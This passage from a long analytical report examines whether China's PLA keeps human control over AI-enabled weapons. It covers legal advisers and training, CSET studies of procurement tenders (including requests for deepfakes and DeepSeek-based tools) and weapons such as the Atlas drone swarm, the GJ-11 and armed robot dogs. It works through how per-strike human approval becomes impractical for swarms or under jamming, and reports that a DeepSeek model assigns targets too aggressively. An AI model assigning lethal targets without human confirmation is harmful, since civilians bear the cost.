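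It is also unclear how easily a PLA lawyer could object to a commander's decision. Finder reports complaints by Chinese military legal officials that commanders thought their word was law, and that a military judge could face demotion if a commander disliked a ruling. If even judges faced that risk, an adviser would probably have found it harder to tell a general to give up a target. The 2015 plan aimed to make military courts more independent and improve the treatment of legal staff, but achieving this would not by itself protect an adviser who objected to a strike.

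None of these sources describes a PLA lawyer changing or stopping an attack, even in an exercise, though armies seldom publicize arguments at headquarters.

### No known course on the law and AI

A Chinese-language search found no PLA course or exercise that combined the law of armed conflict with AI or unmanned systems. One search is weak evidence that none exists, especially because it did not separately cover the PLA's recent training outlines, which set out what units must practise. But as with weapons reviews, an example would have been easy publicity for China, which called in 2021 for operators to be trained.

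Such a course could be simple. Sénéchaud described how El Salvador added software to its army's computerized training centre so that the simulation could produce civilian casualties. Staff officers then had to tell civilians from combatants, choose a course of action and deal with the consequences. A drone unit could do the same with a program that proposes both lawful and unlawful targets, and examiners could record which the crew rejects. A photograph or syllabus from such an exercise would be much better evidence than another workshop for foreign officers.

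Any comparison between the PLA and the US military should take into account that the US Army made law-of-war training optional in 2025, after decades of requiring it. Military Times' *Army slashes mandatory training requirements with regulation update* (2025) reported that commanders could drop it, along with subjects such as combat lifesaving. The U.S. Army's *Army streamlines training requirements to enhance warfighting readiness* presented the changes as a way to give commanders flexibility and let soldiers focus on fighting. A critic writing in Military Times (2025) called the decision on law-of-war training dangerous. The United States has nevertheless published a clearer rule on legal advisers than any found for China. A US government report (2024) cited a directive under which qualified lawyers must be available to advise commanders during exercises and operations.

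### From the classroom to the battlefield

Even good records of training would not show how the PLA would fight. Sénéchaud warned that teaching legal rules does not by itself change behaviour. Before the wars of the 1990s, knowledge of the law in Yugoslavia's forces was "quite remarkable", at least in theory, but it had little effect once the fighting began. In Sénéchaud's view, an army also needs realistic practice, suitable equipment, and doctrine that turns the law into concrete steps. To protect prisoners, for example, a commander needs trucks to move them as well as knowledge of the law.

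Enough training can make a difference, though. Bell (2024), in *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war?*, surveyed 1,126 American officer trainees at the beginning or end of their programmes and asked, among other things, whether they would risk their own unit's safety to limit civilian deaths. After four years at West Point, with intensive teaching in law and ethics, cadets leaned towards protecting civilians. Trainees in a part-time programme and a three-month one changed little or not at all on this question, but they did come to give civilians more weight against military objectives.

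Bell also surveyed veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan. They reported that leaders from West Point enforced the law more often than other leaders did, and that units gave protecting civilians higher priority when their leaders stressed it. These results are not conclusive, because people who choose West Point may already differ from other officers, and veterans who were proud of their unit may have rated both it and its leader highly. Even so, the study suggests that the hours and intensity of PLA training matter more than the number of officers who have attended a class. The PLA's public accounts give attendance figures but hardly any figures for hours of training.

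Nobody could repeat the veterans' survey in China, because the PLA has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. Almost none of its serving officers have commanded troops in a major war, and none have used modern AI in one. Peacekeeping and anti-piracy patrols provide some experience of operating under legal rules, but they rarely force a commander to weigh a valuable target against the lives of people nearby. Bell's survey of trainees did not depend on a war, so the PLA could put the same question to cadets at Chinese academies when they arrive and again when they graduate, and publish the answers.

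## What PLA procurement documents ask for

In a request for proposal, a PLA unit has to tell companies what the product must do, when it must arrive and what the unit will pay. The unit's staff write for Chinese engineers and salespeople, so they have little reason to mention human control unless someone in the unit wants it.

### How a request works

In November 2024 the PLA's National University of Defense Technology invited bids for a truck that could drive itself while hunting small drones. Its radar had to detect a drone 4 kilometres away, and its camera had to lock on at 3 kilometres. The truck also had to carry a microwave device that could counter the drone from at least 1.5 kilometres. The university offered 4.4 million yuan, roughly $600,000, and wanted the truck within 90 days.

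The university starred some requirements, including one for emergency stops, and would reject any bid that missed a starred requirement. It planned to pay 30% once the contract took effect, 65% after the truck passed its acceptance tests, and the last 5% after a three-year warranty. The winning company would therefore have to satisfy the university's testers before it received most of its money, whereas a spokesman can promise that humans can always stop a weapon without ever having to demonstrate it.

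But we can't tell from a requirement alone why it was included. The university might have wanted emergency stops because of the law, or to prevent a ten-tonne truck from hitting students.

### CSET's two collections

Most of what outsiders know about these documents comes from researchers at CSET. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices from 2023 and 2024 announcing the winners of AI-related PLA contracts. Of these, 2,090 gave a contract value, for a total of $535.5 million and an average of about $256,000.

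State-owned defence companies and research institutes with old ties to the PLA still dominated the list of top contract winners. But McFaul and colleagues found that nearly three-quarters of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership. Some of these firms mainly serve civilian customers and may know nothing about the law of armed conflict. If the PLA wanted them to build in legal safeguards, someone would have to tell them, either in the procurement request or later.

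Award notices contain little detail about the product, so for *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) gathered more than 9,000 requests that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They identified AI-related documents using a list of Chinese keywords together with the judgement of GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Their definition of "AI-related" was broad, covering AI chips and data labelling as well as autonomous vehicles and decision software.

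The same model translated each request into English and extracted the main details, and the researchers checked a subset of the results. They then read a large subset of the requests, going back to the original Chinese, to find ones about command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. They did not count the requests in each category, because some were too vague and others covered several tasks. Their study is therefore good evidence of what the PLA asked for, but not of how often.

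Probasco and colleagues also left most robots and autonomous vehicles for a later study, which matters here because those products are the most likely to need an abort function. Searches up to early December 2026 did not find that study. The nearest substitute is CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), the *Foreign Affairs* essay by the same three researchers. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, it drew on three years of requests and covered uncrewed combat vehicles. However, an essay for general readers cannot replace a study of the clauses.

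### What the PLA wanted

Most of the targeting requests concerned finding, identifying and tracking targets, and a few concerned assessing damage after a strike. PLA units wanted software to follow ships by combining data from several sensors, recognize submarines by their sound, and spot camouflaged people. Some requests were for technology to guide weapons, either by helping missiles tell their targets from background clutter or by improving torpedo homing.

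A missile that reliably tells a tank from a barn is less likely to kill civilians, but it is also more effective, so the PLA would want better recognition even if it didn't care about sparing them. Probasco and colleagues describe no targeting request for software that recognizes a hospital, an ambulance or a soldier trying to surrender. They did find many requests for tools to learn the routine patterns of ships at sea. They say the purpose was to detect anything unusual, though such tools could also help a crew avoid sinking a merchant ship.

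The PLA also wanted help with decisions much broader than whether to carry out a single strike. Some requests were for systems that would use news, social media and business data to predict social unrest, political tensions and natural disasters. At least one was for a system to help commanders plan a response to major events. If such a system misclassified a routine exercise as preparation for war, a commander could make a terrible decision even with a human fully "in the loop". Probasco and colleagues worry about this kind of miscalculation, and about how the United States would send signals to a government that uses software to interpret them.

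For the battlefield, one unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another wanted a low-delay communications system for "multi-domain support fire and reconnaissance."

Several requests were for deepfakes, meaning realistic fake video, images or audio. One unit wanted a "fake sample library" built from open sources in at least ten languages, with tools to replace people's faces and heads in videos. Another request was for portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet, and another was for deepfake systems that would work alongside translation loudspeakers and drones that make public announcements. Other requests were for systems that detect deepfakes, which any military might reasonably want.

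The Tibet request is some of the clearest evidence in the collection that ethical concerns did not stop a PLA unit from requesting a system. Probasco and colleagues suggest that the system could be used to manipulate public opinion in Tibet. The law of armed conflict doesn't cover propaganda aimed at a country's own people in peacetime, so any restraint would have to come from ethics or domestic law. Somebody may later have rejected the purchase on those grounds, but the request was at least published.

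PLA units also asked for tools to monitor people, perhaps including their own personnel. The tools would score personnel by the dangerous websites they had registered on, search phones for signs of gambling, and detect software that gets around China's internet controls. Probasco and colleagues often couldn't tell whether the targets were soldiers or civilians. If they were soldiers, the requests fit the Party's interest in controlling the army, and they show that PLA buyers can describe a monitoring system in great detail when they want one.

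### Two requests beside China's public positions

The PLA has requested algorithms that would determine a satellite's orbit and orientation, and others that low-flying satellites could use to observe higher ones. Probasco and colleagues treat these requests as further evidence of offensive plans in space. They compare them with China's statements that it "always advocates the peaceful use of outer space" and opposes an arms race there.

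The comparison is weaker than it sounds. The Chinese word for "target", 目标, can also mean an object being observed, and the researchers acknowledge that some of these requests may have been about surveillance. An operator can use the same orbital calculation to attack a satellite or to avoid colliding with it. China has already shown that it can destroy satellites in orbit, which is much better evidence of its capabilities than a request for tracking software.

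The request to control more than 80 aircraft bears more directly on human control. In 2021 Chinese officials called on countries to try to ensure that humans can suspend relevant weapon systems at any time. If all 80 aircraft were armed and each found a target, one operator spending 30 seconds on each target would need 40 minutes to check them all. Ten operators would need four minutes. We don't know how many operators the unit planned to use or whether the aircraft would carry weapons, so we can't tell whether it expected anyone to approve individual attacks.

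A central control system might make China's promise easier to keep, because one person could recall every aircraft with a single order. But that order may not reach aircraft 200 miles away if an enemy jams the radio. A unit that took the promise seriously would specify what the aircraft must do in that case, such as circle or fly home. Probasco and colleagues report no such requirement, though they mention this request only briefly and may have left the requirement out.

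In October 2025, Reuters similarly compared documents with official statements. Its reporters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records, and found two dozen tenders and patents for drones that could recognize and track targets and work in formation "with little human intervention". They compared these with Chinese defence leaders' public commitment to human control. A drone that keeps its place in a formation without help doesn't break that commitment. An ability to attack without approval would matter much more, but Reuters did not report whether the documents addressed this.

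### DeepSeek in PLA tenders

PLA buyers also ask for language models by name, especially those from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download and run many of its models. Probasco and colleagues found requests for DeepSeek models in their collection from 2023 and 2024, and such notices became more frequent during 2025. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek, and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reports dozens of procurement documents over six months that explicitly called for DeepSeek-based tools. Private companies won most of the contracts.

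Many of these uses are fairly ordinary. In April 2026 McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, described a PLA unit that wanted DeepSeek to translate, answer questions, write documents and analyse flight paths. But they also found a request for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of uncrewed vehicles, and another for "psychological attack" and propaganda. A unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training range that would connect to DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack".

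A tender for a system that commands a group of vehicles would be a good place to ask for human approval and a record of decisions. According to Cheung and Lau, PLA authors have warned that a compact DeepSeek model sometimes assigns targets too aggressively, and institutions that support the models still want oversight that preserves human authority. If the PLA put those warnings into its tenders, that would be strong evidence of influence. None of these three accounts mentions such a tender, but they focus mostly on what the PLA was buying and whose technology it used.

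### Looking for a human check

CSET's study of procurement requests describes none that require human approval before an attack, a way to abort one, a log of the machine's decisions, an explanation of its recommendations, or a legal check. The closest examples concern other work or are vague. One unit wanted to display network traffic to help its operators make better-informed security decisions. Another wanted software to coordinate autonomous systems and support feedback on "human or agent" scheduling, but it is unclear whether a person had to approve anything.

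CSET could probably look further without collecting new data. McFaul and colleagues published the search terms they used to find AI-related documents, which include the Chinese for "human in the loop", "explainable" and "traceability", but they didn't publish a count for each term. Even with those counts, someone would have to read the documents, because "traceability" might refer to an AI recommendation or to a batch of spare parts.

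The self-driving truck is the best example found of a PLA buyer insisting on human control. The university required emergency stops on the truck and by remote control, with at least three ways to halt it, so that stopping could be controlled "at any time". It also required quick switching between manual, autonomous and remote driving. Both requirements were marked with a star. The university also asked, without a star, for electronic boundaries, remote operation of the microwave device, and the ability to save and replay position and image data.

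This is close to the wording of China's 2021 pledge, but the emergency stops are for the truck, and the university doesn't mention one for the microwave device. The university was building that device itself, so the company didn't need to know how it would fire. The tender therefore doesn't show whether an operator would have to approve every shot or the device could fire at anything the radar found. It gives a small consumer drone, the DJI Phantom 4, as the typical target and sets no requirement for telling an enemy's drone from a hobbyist's.

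The university did require the truck to meet laws and regulations on vehicle parts, and it referred to a Chinese military standard on system safety. The emergency stops therefore look like normal engineering caution, and a civilian company testing a self-driving lorry would want them too. They show that the PLA will pay for a human override, but not that ethical or legal concerns about war are the reason.

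A 2022 research call included a requirement meant to prevent accidents. Its project list, *2022年度共用信息系统装备预研（基础类项目）指南清单（公开项目）*, offered 2 million yuan for a helmet system that would let soldiers in urban special operations select targets and trigger commands with their eyes. At least 90% of triggers had to be correct, and false triggers could not exceed 5%. It is unclear from the list whether the system would control weapons. A 5% error rate might be acceptable for opening a map but would be alarming for firing a weapon, and the listed requirements include no second step to confirm a command.

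PLA buyers know how to ask for records. In July 2026 the National University of Defense Technology sought software to screen office documents for sensitive content. It wanted the system to archive its results, keep the review process traceable, and record who did what and the software's confidence levels. A tender for a targeting system could include almost the same clause, but the purpose here was presumably to protect secrets, and no lives depended on the results.

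In a civilian tender from September 2026, Fujian's provincial industry department sought an AI system to help officials enforce radio regulations. The tender specified that the system would not replace officers in carrying out their legal duties, that all its output would be for reference only, and that it had to keep the sources behind its answers. Chinese officials can therefore write a clear rule about human responsibility into a software purchase. These searches found no comparable clause in a military tender, but they covered only a handful of full tenders.

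### Requirements that enter through standards

A request can include a rule by citing a document that contains it. In April 2024, the National University of Defense Technology told bidders to follow a military guide to software safety, GJB/Z 102A-2012, when making a system stable. The tender gave examples such as backup components and fault recovery, but a bidder would need the guide to know everything it recommends. GJB is the label for China's national military standards, and the truck tender cited two of them, on safety and reliability.

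If a standard for weapon software required an operator to confirm each attack, a PLA unit could cite the standard's number in a tender without repeating the requirement. Someone searching the tender for "human approval" would then miss it. A citation also doesn't prove that anyone thought about civilians near the target, because "safety" in these standards can mean protecting the crew and the equipment.

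Draft standards are worth watching because they are published for comment. In January 2026 a Chinese association for the peaceful use of military technology completed a draft of technical requirements for counter-drone systems for military and civilian use. That draft would be a natural place for a rule about who may authorize jamming or shooting down a drone. A standard with such a rule would be stronger evidence than a single tender if PLA units began to cite it.

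### What a missing clause can show

In most of these requests, the absence of a safeguard is weak evidence that the PLA doesn't want one. For example, a navy laboratory might want software that identifies submarines from sonar recordings. The software only reports that a sound is probably a submarine. A button for human approval belongs in the system that launches the torpedo, which another supplier may build, so the laboratory would have no reason to ask the sonar company for an abort function.

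The tender for the self-driving truck, which carries a microwave weapon, presents the same problem. It didn't require approval for each shot, but the company wasn't supplying the part that would need that requirement. The omission therefore doesn't mean that the PLA didn't want approval. A missing clause would be much more informative in a request for a complete system that picks targets and sends them to weapons, especially if the PLA described the rest of the system in detail.

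Even then, the public text may be incomplete. In July 2025 the National University of Defense Technology told bidders for a software contract that the winner would have to sign a confidentiality agreement before receiving specific development standards. The software was largely for managing postgraduate admissions and courses. If the PLA withholds details about administrative software, it probably withholds more about software for attacking ships.

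CSET's collection also contains no classified documents, and Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapon systems. The PLA may therefore set its strictest rules, or its most permissive ones, in documents that outsiders never see. Most of the published requests were probably for trials, and a unit might leave legal requirements until it decides to field a product. It would be a little worrying if the PLA did this routinely, because safeguards cost least to add at the start.

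The requests also don't show what the PLA adopted. Reuters couldn't establish whether the PLA received the scouting robot dogs it sought in November 2024. A later Reuters review of more than 100 procurement notices, patents, studies and other records found growing research into humanoid robots but no evidence that an operational PLA unit had an armed one, according to Humanoid.guide's *China accelerates research into military humanoid robots*.

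Finally, other researchers can't easily check CSET's work. Probasco and colleagues say they cite no individual documents because the requests are sensitive and no longer accessible online. They invite questions about their sources. There is no particular reason to doubt their summaries, but readers can't tell from a short quotation whether the rest of the request asked for human approval.

### A study that could answer the question

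Researchers could settle what the published requests say about oversight by reading them for this purpose. The main challenge would be choosing documents where a safeguard ought to appear. They could begin by sorting the requests into four groups: complete weapons or armed vehicles, software that recommends or assigns targets, general sensing and analysis, and office or maintenance work. They should read every request in the first two groups and a random sample of the third, but could skip the fourth because it would add little.

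CSET's 9,000 requests are the obvious starting point, if CSET agrees to share them. *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2024), by Datenna, a company that sells data on China, describes another archive of more than 850,000 PLA procurement records. It includes 1,617 announcements since 2020 with "smart" or "intelligence" in their titles. Researchers would need to work out how complete each collection is. Cheung and Lau say the PLA's procurement site posts around 25,000 notices a day. At that rate, it would post more notices in five weeks than Datenna's whole archive contains, though the two figures may not measure the same thing.

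Two people who read Chinese should then examine each document separately and compare their answers. For each one, they would record whether the buyer asked for:

- a person's approval before an attack;
- a way to stop an attack, and a rule for what happens if the radio link fails;
- a log of the system's recommendations and the operator's decisions;
- an explanation that an operator could use to check a recommendation;
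- a legal review, or limits on where and against what the system may operate.

Researchers should also record whether each requirement was compulsory (starred), whether it applied to the weapon or only to the vehicle carrying it, and what reason the buyer gave. A starred requirement to stop an attack when civilians appear would be strong evidence of legal restraint, while a requirement to stop when friendly troops appear would suggest that the buyer distrusts the technology. If the request cited a military standard, they would have to read the standard too or mark the answer as unknown.

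Comparing PLA requests with similar American solicitations would show how much we can infer from the absence of legal reviews in the PLA's requests. Each PLA request should be paired with an American solicitation from about the same time, with a similar budget and purpose. For example, Probasco and colleagues cite a US Navy solicitation from April 2025 for an AI agent to combine and interpret data, which could be paired with a PLA request for ship-tracking software. The US military has publicly described how it reviews weapons, so if its solicitations also rarely mention legal reviews, we could infer almost nothing from their absence in PLA requests.

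The researchers would have plenty of American documents to choose from. OODA's *AI*, an online index, listed 255 active US government AI procurements in August 2026. They included a Navy request that favoured more transparent systems and a Department of War call for a self-replicating swarm. The index's one-sentence summary of the swarm call mentions no human control, but judging the Pentagon by that summary would be as unfair as judging the PLA by a few quoted lines. The researchers would also have to remove duplicates, since several American offices often post the same requirement, according to OODA's *About The Demand Signal*.

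A few hundred documents from each country could be enough for the study. Suppose 20% of the American requests asked for human approval but only 10% of the Chinese ones did. That difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance with 300 documents from each country, but it easily could with 50. The PLA may not have published 300 requests for armed systems, in which case the researchers would have to rely more on requests for targeting software and draw weaker conclusions about weapons.

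Even a large difference wouldn't show what the PLA does with a finished weapon, because its engineers could later add or remove an approval step. But a clear result would show whether the PLA asks its suppliers for the safeguards that Chinese diplomats recommend to other countries. A team could start with the request to control 80 aircraft and the request for DeepSeek to command uncrewed vehicles, since CSET's researchers have already read both.

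## Human control in the weapons China has shown, tested and exported

A PLA unit can leave human approval out of a tender and decide later whether to require it, but a finished weapon either needs that approval to fire or doesn't. To assess human control over a weapon, an outsider needs to know whether the PLA uses it or only displays it, which steps between finding a target and firing the software performs, and who can approve or stop an attack. The source of each claim also matters, because almost all public information about how these weapons work comes from Chinese state media or the companies that sell them.

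### What a parade or an airshow can reveal

China's military parade in September 2025 included robot "wolves", laser weapons and giant underwater drones, according to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi. The Zhuhai airshow, which opened on 7 December 2026, has a 12,000-square-metre weaponry hall with more than 460 items, over 30% of them new or upgraded, according to China Military Online's *Digital and Intelligent Military Equipment Takes Spotlight at Airshow China 2026* (2026). The airshow is the only regular event where the public can see Chinese weapons up close, particularly export models (Zhao, *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show*, 2026).

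China uses its biennial air show at Zhuhai to impress its own people and foreign governments, and to find buyers, according to Military Times' *The PLA super-sizes its weapons displays it at China's biennial air show* (2026). A buyer might ask how an operator cancels a strike, but other observers mostly see the outside of the aircraft, which reveals very little about human control. *Two PLA Air Force stealth UAVs with undisclosed designations draw attention* (Liang, 2026) reported on two stealth drones at the show, one of which had also been in the 2025 parade. Chinese internet users guessed that they might be escorts for crewed fighters, reconnaissance aircraft or practice targets. If observers can't tell whether a drone is meant to attack or to serve as a target, they also can't tell who would approve its attacks.

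Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, made the same point about Chinese drones in general, that appearance alone doesn't show how much a drone depends on remote control. A software update could change that dependence without changing the airframe. NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, inferred from the parade that the PLA was rapidly preparing stealth drones for use, provided the equipment and the official explanations can be taken at face value.

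The day before the airshow opened, the PLA Air Force held a seminar in Zhuhai on uncrewed intelligent technology, with representatives from more than 30 countries. Xinhua's *Chinese Air Force calls for peaceful development of unmanned intelligence* (2026) reports that a Chinese air force official called for countries to coordinate their rules and tackle governance problems together. It is mildly encouraging that the air force raised the subject itself instead of leaving it to diplomats. But the official was addressing a foreign audience, and Xinhua reported no rule for the air force's own drones.

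### The Atlas drone swarm

Atlas, made by the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, launches and controls a swarm of small fixed-wing drones. The launch vehicle first appeared at Zhuhai in November 2024, and on 25 March 2026 Chinese state television released footage of the whole system attacking a target on a test range (CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026)). The trade publication Army Recognition pointed out that the footage mattered because it showed the full process, not only the hardware.

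Staff had set out three targets that looked alike. The swarm's task was to destroy the command vehicle, according to the narrator of *Inside China's Drone Swarm*, a film about the test that survives online as a machine-made transcript. So people chose the kind of target, and the software worked out which of the three objects matched. One drone then locked on to the command vehicle and hit it. The software also kept the drones in formation and prevented collisions. According to the film, a reserve drone could take over when another was lost.

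Zhang Wei, an engineer on the project, told viewers that the swarm had "autonomously identified" the vehicle and that "we will carry out an autonomous strike". The footage shows an operator at work, but CCTV doesn't explain whether this person had to approve the strike. Unless the operator confirmed the target, Atlas was an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition.

The test was also easy. The staff knew the right answer, and neither account mentions civilian vehicles or jamming. The vehicle bore the manufacturer's logo, and the broadcast did not identify a PLA unit that uses the system. Atlas is therefore best described as tested, and the test is better evidence of what a state company can build than of the rules the PLA would give its crews.

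### Sixteen minutes of approvals

According to CCTV, one operator can control up to 96 Atlas drones. If all 96 carried warheads and each found a different target, an operator who spent ten seconds per target checking the picture for civilians before approving the strike would need 16 minutes to get through them all. In that time a lorry moving at 40 kilometres an hour would travel more than ten kilometres, so many of the later targets would no longer be where the drones first found them.

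Each launch vehicle carries 48 drones and releases one every three seconds, so two vehicles together could launch all 96 in under two and a half minutes. Suppose an operator began approving targets at the first launch and spent ten seconds on each, which is little time to judge whether civilians are nearby. That operator would have approved about 14 targets by the time the last drone launched. Keeping up with the launchers would take seven operators.

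This is close to the worst case, because some of the drones would carry cameras or jammers instead of warheads, and several might attack the same target. If 32 of the 96 were attack drones with separate targets, the approvals would take five minutes and 20 seconds. The March test had one target, so a single approval would have been enough. A human check on every strike is therefore practical for a small attack, but it becomes impractical when a commander wants to hit dozens of targets before the enemy can react, which is one of the main reasons to buy a swarm.

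A commander in that position could add operators, but that would give up the advantage of needing only one. Cutting each approval to a second or two would defeat most of the purpose of requiring approval. The remaining option is to approve a task, such as destroying every command vehicle in a valley during the next 20 minutes, and let the software choose the targets.

Approving a task can still be a serious decision. If the valley is empty of civilians, the vehicles have a distinctive shape and the drones stop after 20 minutes, a careful commander might reasonably judge in advance that every likely strike would be lawful. But if the order covers any military vehicle in a populated province for a whole day, the commander can't know what will be beside those vehicles when the drones arrive. A bus might pull up beside a command vehicle in the 12th minute. An operator approving every strike could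 notice it, but one supervising 96 drones would probably need the software to point it out, and nobody has said that Atlas does this.

### Would approving the task meet China's standard?

An operator who assigns the task, watches the Atlas swarm and can call it back would probably satisfy China's 2021 call for human control and a way to suspend weapons. Atlas is also far from having the five traits that would make a weapon "unacceptable" to China, since it attacks selected targets and someone can presumably stop it.

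China's 2022 rules for "acceptable" weapons are harder to satisfy, because they also require compliance with distinction, proportionality and precautions. A swarm's compliance would depend on the limits in the order and on how often the software confused one vehicle with another. The manufacturer has publicized a successful strike but has not published an error rate.

The broadcast was awkward for Beijing because it came two weeks after China's defence ministry had warned against giving algorithms power over life and death. Officials could reply that the person who ordered the task made that decision and the software only carried it out. This is a defensible reading of human control, but it would allow an operator to order 96 strikes without seeing any of the targets. Atlas seems compatible with China's standard more because the standard is loose than because the design is restrained.

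### When the radio link fails

People can supervise a swarm only while its radio link works, and the developers want Atlas to rely less on that link. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) quotes engineers in a Chinese state television video who claim that the drones can finish the mission together "even with zero signal" and operate "without human controls". If that is true of the current system, nobody could recall the swarm once an enemy had jammed the link.

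Other accounts make independence from human control sound more like an aim. The narrator of *Inside China's Drone Swarm* describes coordination without signals as a goal, and large-scale autonomy without human control as something to achieve "ultimately". eWeek's *China Unveils Rifle-Armed Robot Dog 'Wolf Packs' for AI Warfare*, drawing on the South China Morning Post, also reports that Zhang described "coordination without communication" as the goal. These accounts probably go back to the same broadcasts, so they don't confirm one another. Still, it seems safer to treat this independence as a stated ambition than as a feature the company has demonstrated.

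The ambition still matters, because human control is hardest to keep under jamming. A team that prioritized human control could program the drones to return after losing contact, or to finish only an attack that the operator had already approved. None of these accounts mentions such a rule. They describe a wish for the mission to continue, although a manufacturer advertising a weapon has an obvious reason to stress this.

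### The GJ-11 stealth drone

The GJ-11 is a tailless stealth drone that carries its weapons inside its body. In November 2025 the PLA Air Force released a promotional film showing the drone flying with a J-20 stealth fighter and a J-16D electronic warfare aircraft, according to the South China Morning Post. The drone flew in front, where it could get closer to targets than a crewed aircraft would.

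The Defense Post wrote that the GJ-11 appeared to be flying autonomously or semi-autonomously, but only in formation and not in complex manoeuvres. In the film, a controller tells the J-20 pilot that the drone has reached its position, and the pilot confirms that they are working together. This suggests that people direct the drone's mission, but published accounts of the film describe no request for permission to fire. The film was made for an anniversary, so the producers may have written the conversation to sound good.

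Better evidence came a year later, on 9 November 2026, when state television revealed that two women from the air force's first group of self-trained female drone operators had hit the target with their first shot in the GJ-11's first live-fire strike. A military expert quoted in Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026) said the drone was probably ready for combat. Newdick (2026) reported in *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV* that Beijing also promoted the drone's ability to work with J-16 and J-20 fighters.

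The GJ-11 therefore seems further along than Atlas, since the air force has flown it and fired its weapons. The credit given to the operators suggests that they took a real part in the attack. They may have found the target and aimed the weapon themselves, or approved a target that the software had found. Two people apparently shared one GJ-11 strike, whereas the Atlas team advertises one person for 96 drones. Human approval is much easier when each aircraft has its own crew.

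Radio transmissions can help an enemy find a stealth drone, so constant contact with its crew is risky. One solution is to supervise it from a nearby aircraft. NIDS describes the two-seat J-20S as developing into an airborne command centre, and the officer in the second seat could direct drones over a shorter link. That would keep a human in control, but closer to the fighting. However, Gerald Mako reports in a June 2026 article for the Lieber Institute that the GJ-11 is meant to have a high degree of autonomy in navigation, electronic warfare and strike missions. If he is right, the first live-fire strike may be better evidence of how the air force trains its crews than of what they will have to do once the drone is finished.

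### Robot dogs and wolves

*Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World* (Younten, 2026) lists eight exercises, tests and demonstrations of four-legged robots by PLA forces facing India between September 2024 and April 2026. At least four involved armed robots. In one, held at over 4,300 metres, robots scouted, cleared mines, attacked and carried medical supplies. Defense Mirror's *China Reveals Robot Wolves* reports that a soldier described such robots as "newly commissioned" equipment during an exercise in July 2025.

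Younten concludes that the robots are now part of standing doctrine, but acknowledges that the primary sources are Chinese state media and official accounts, and that many PLA units lack the confidence and skill to use autonomous systems. Some units seem to have armed robots and train with them, but it is unclear how many could use them well in a war.

The early robots did little by themselves. Janes reports that one smaller robot dog could plan a route and approach a target, but that soldiers steered it remotely to scout streets during an exercise. Chinese sources now say the robot wolves can do more by themselves. *China's War Wolves*, a memo by Singleton, Burnham and colleagues (2026) for a hawkish American think tank, cites a report that when the robots are within about 150 metres of an enemy position, they can rapidly detect and track targets and be ready to engage them.

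*China's robotic wolves add more teeth to modern combat* (Asia News Network, 2026), apparently a China Daily article, makes the clearest public claim about permission to fire. It says that robots from the state-owned China North Industries Group lock on to a target, send the information to their human controllers and wait for "firing permission". eWeek, citing the South China Morning Post's account of a state television series, similarly reports that the wolves identify targets by themselves but need a human to confirm a strike.

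This is human-in-the-loop control in the plain sense, and better than anything published about Atlas. But China Daily was describing a product the company was promoting to foreign buyers. The article doesn't cite a PLA regulation, and the PLA may use other models. The rule in this company's software might not apply to robots from other developers. Defense Mirror names a different company, China South Industries Group, as the developer of the wolf it describes, and other PLA robots are converted commercial ones.

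Getting human approval also takes little time here. One formation in Singleton and colleagues' memo sends two wolves forward and keeps a third in reserve. At ten seconds each, approving one target for each wolf would take half a minute. The wolves carry rifles, grenade launchers and small missiles with a range of hundreds of metres, and they often work just ahead of infantry. Those soldiers have good reason to want a human check, because a wolf that mistakes them for the enemy could kill them. Their safety explains the rule at least as well as the law does.

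Singleton and colleagues also report that PLA writings describe a model of "human-set intent, machine-executed operations", in which commanders set objectives and limits and machines do the rest. The phrase may describe what the PLA thinks other militaries are doing, because the footnote cites a Chinese article whose title is about foreign militaries. If it describes the PLA's own approach, it would fit the Atlas problem. More usefully, Singleton and colleagues observe that open PLA sources contain much less about keeping human oversight reliable when machines act fast and communications are poor, conditions in which a wolf's request for permission might not get through.

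### Underwater drones and loitering weapons

Human control is hardest to maintain over the giant underwater drones shown in the September 2025 parade, because most radio signals fade within a few metres of seawater. A submerged drone could come up to receive permission before firing a torpedo, but this might reveal its position, and the delay might cause it to lose the target. If the PLA wanted such a drone to attack ships far from China, it would have to accept those risks or let the drone attack under instructions programmed before it left.

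The parade didn't show which the PLA prefers, or even whether these drones carry weapons. A drone that only listens for submarines doesn't need permission to fire. In 2020 Kania reported that the Chinese navy had tested a range of underwater vehicles for scientific or military missions, and that fully autonomous submarines seemed to be a long-term goal, while software to help recognize sounds looked more feasible in the meantime. The technology has improved a great deal since then, so those estimates are a poor guide to what the drones on parade can do. There is no public information about who can stop one of them after it dives.

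The evidence on loitering weapons and other small attack drones is mostly sales claims. Hosford found a small Chinese company, Xuzhou Shuotai Technology, advertising a camera module with "autonomous target recognition" for a small quadcopter. The company markets it for "AI visual strike". Normally the pilot of such a drone steers it by live video until it hits something. Recognition software could take over if jamming cut the video in the last few seconds, after the pilot had chosen the target. It could also search for targets with no pilot involved. The description doesn't distinguish between these uses, though they differ greatly in how much control a person has.

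A weapon can also allow both human control and autonomous operation. Kania quotes a senior designer of Chinese cruise missiles who expected commanders to be able to control future missiles in real time, add tasks during flight, or fire and forget them. Commanders would then choose for each mission whether to keep a human in control. An inspector could examine the missile and confirm that a person is able to intervene, but not whether PLA officers must keep that option open.

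### Exported drones at war

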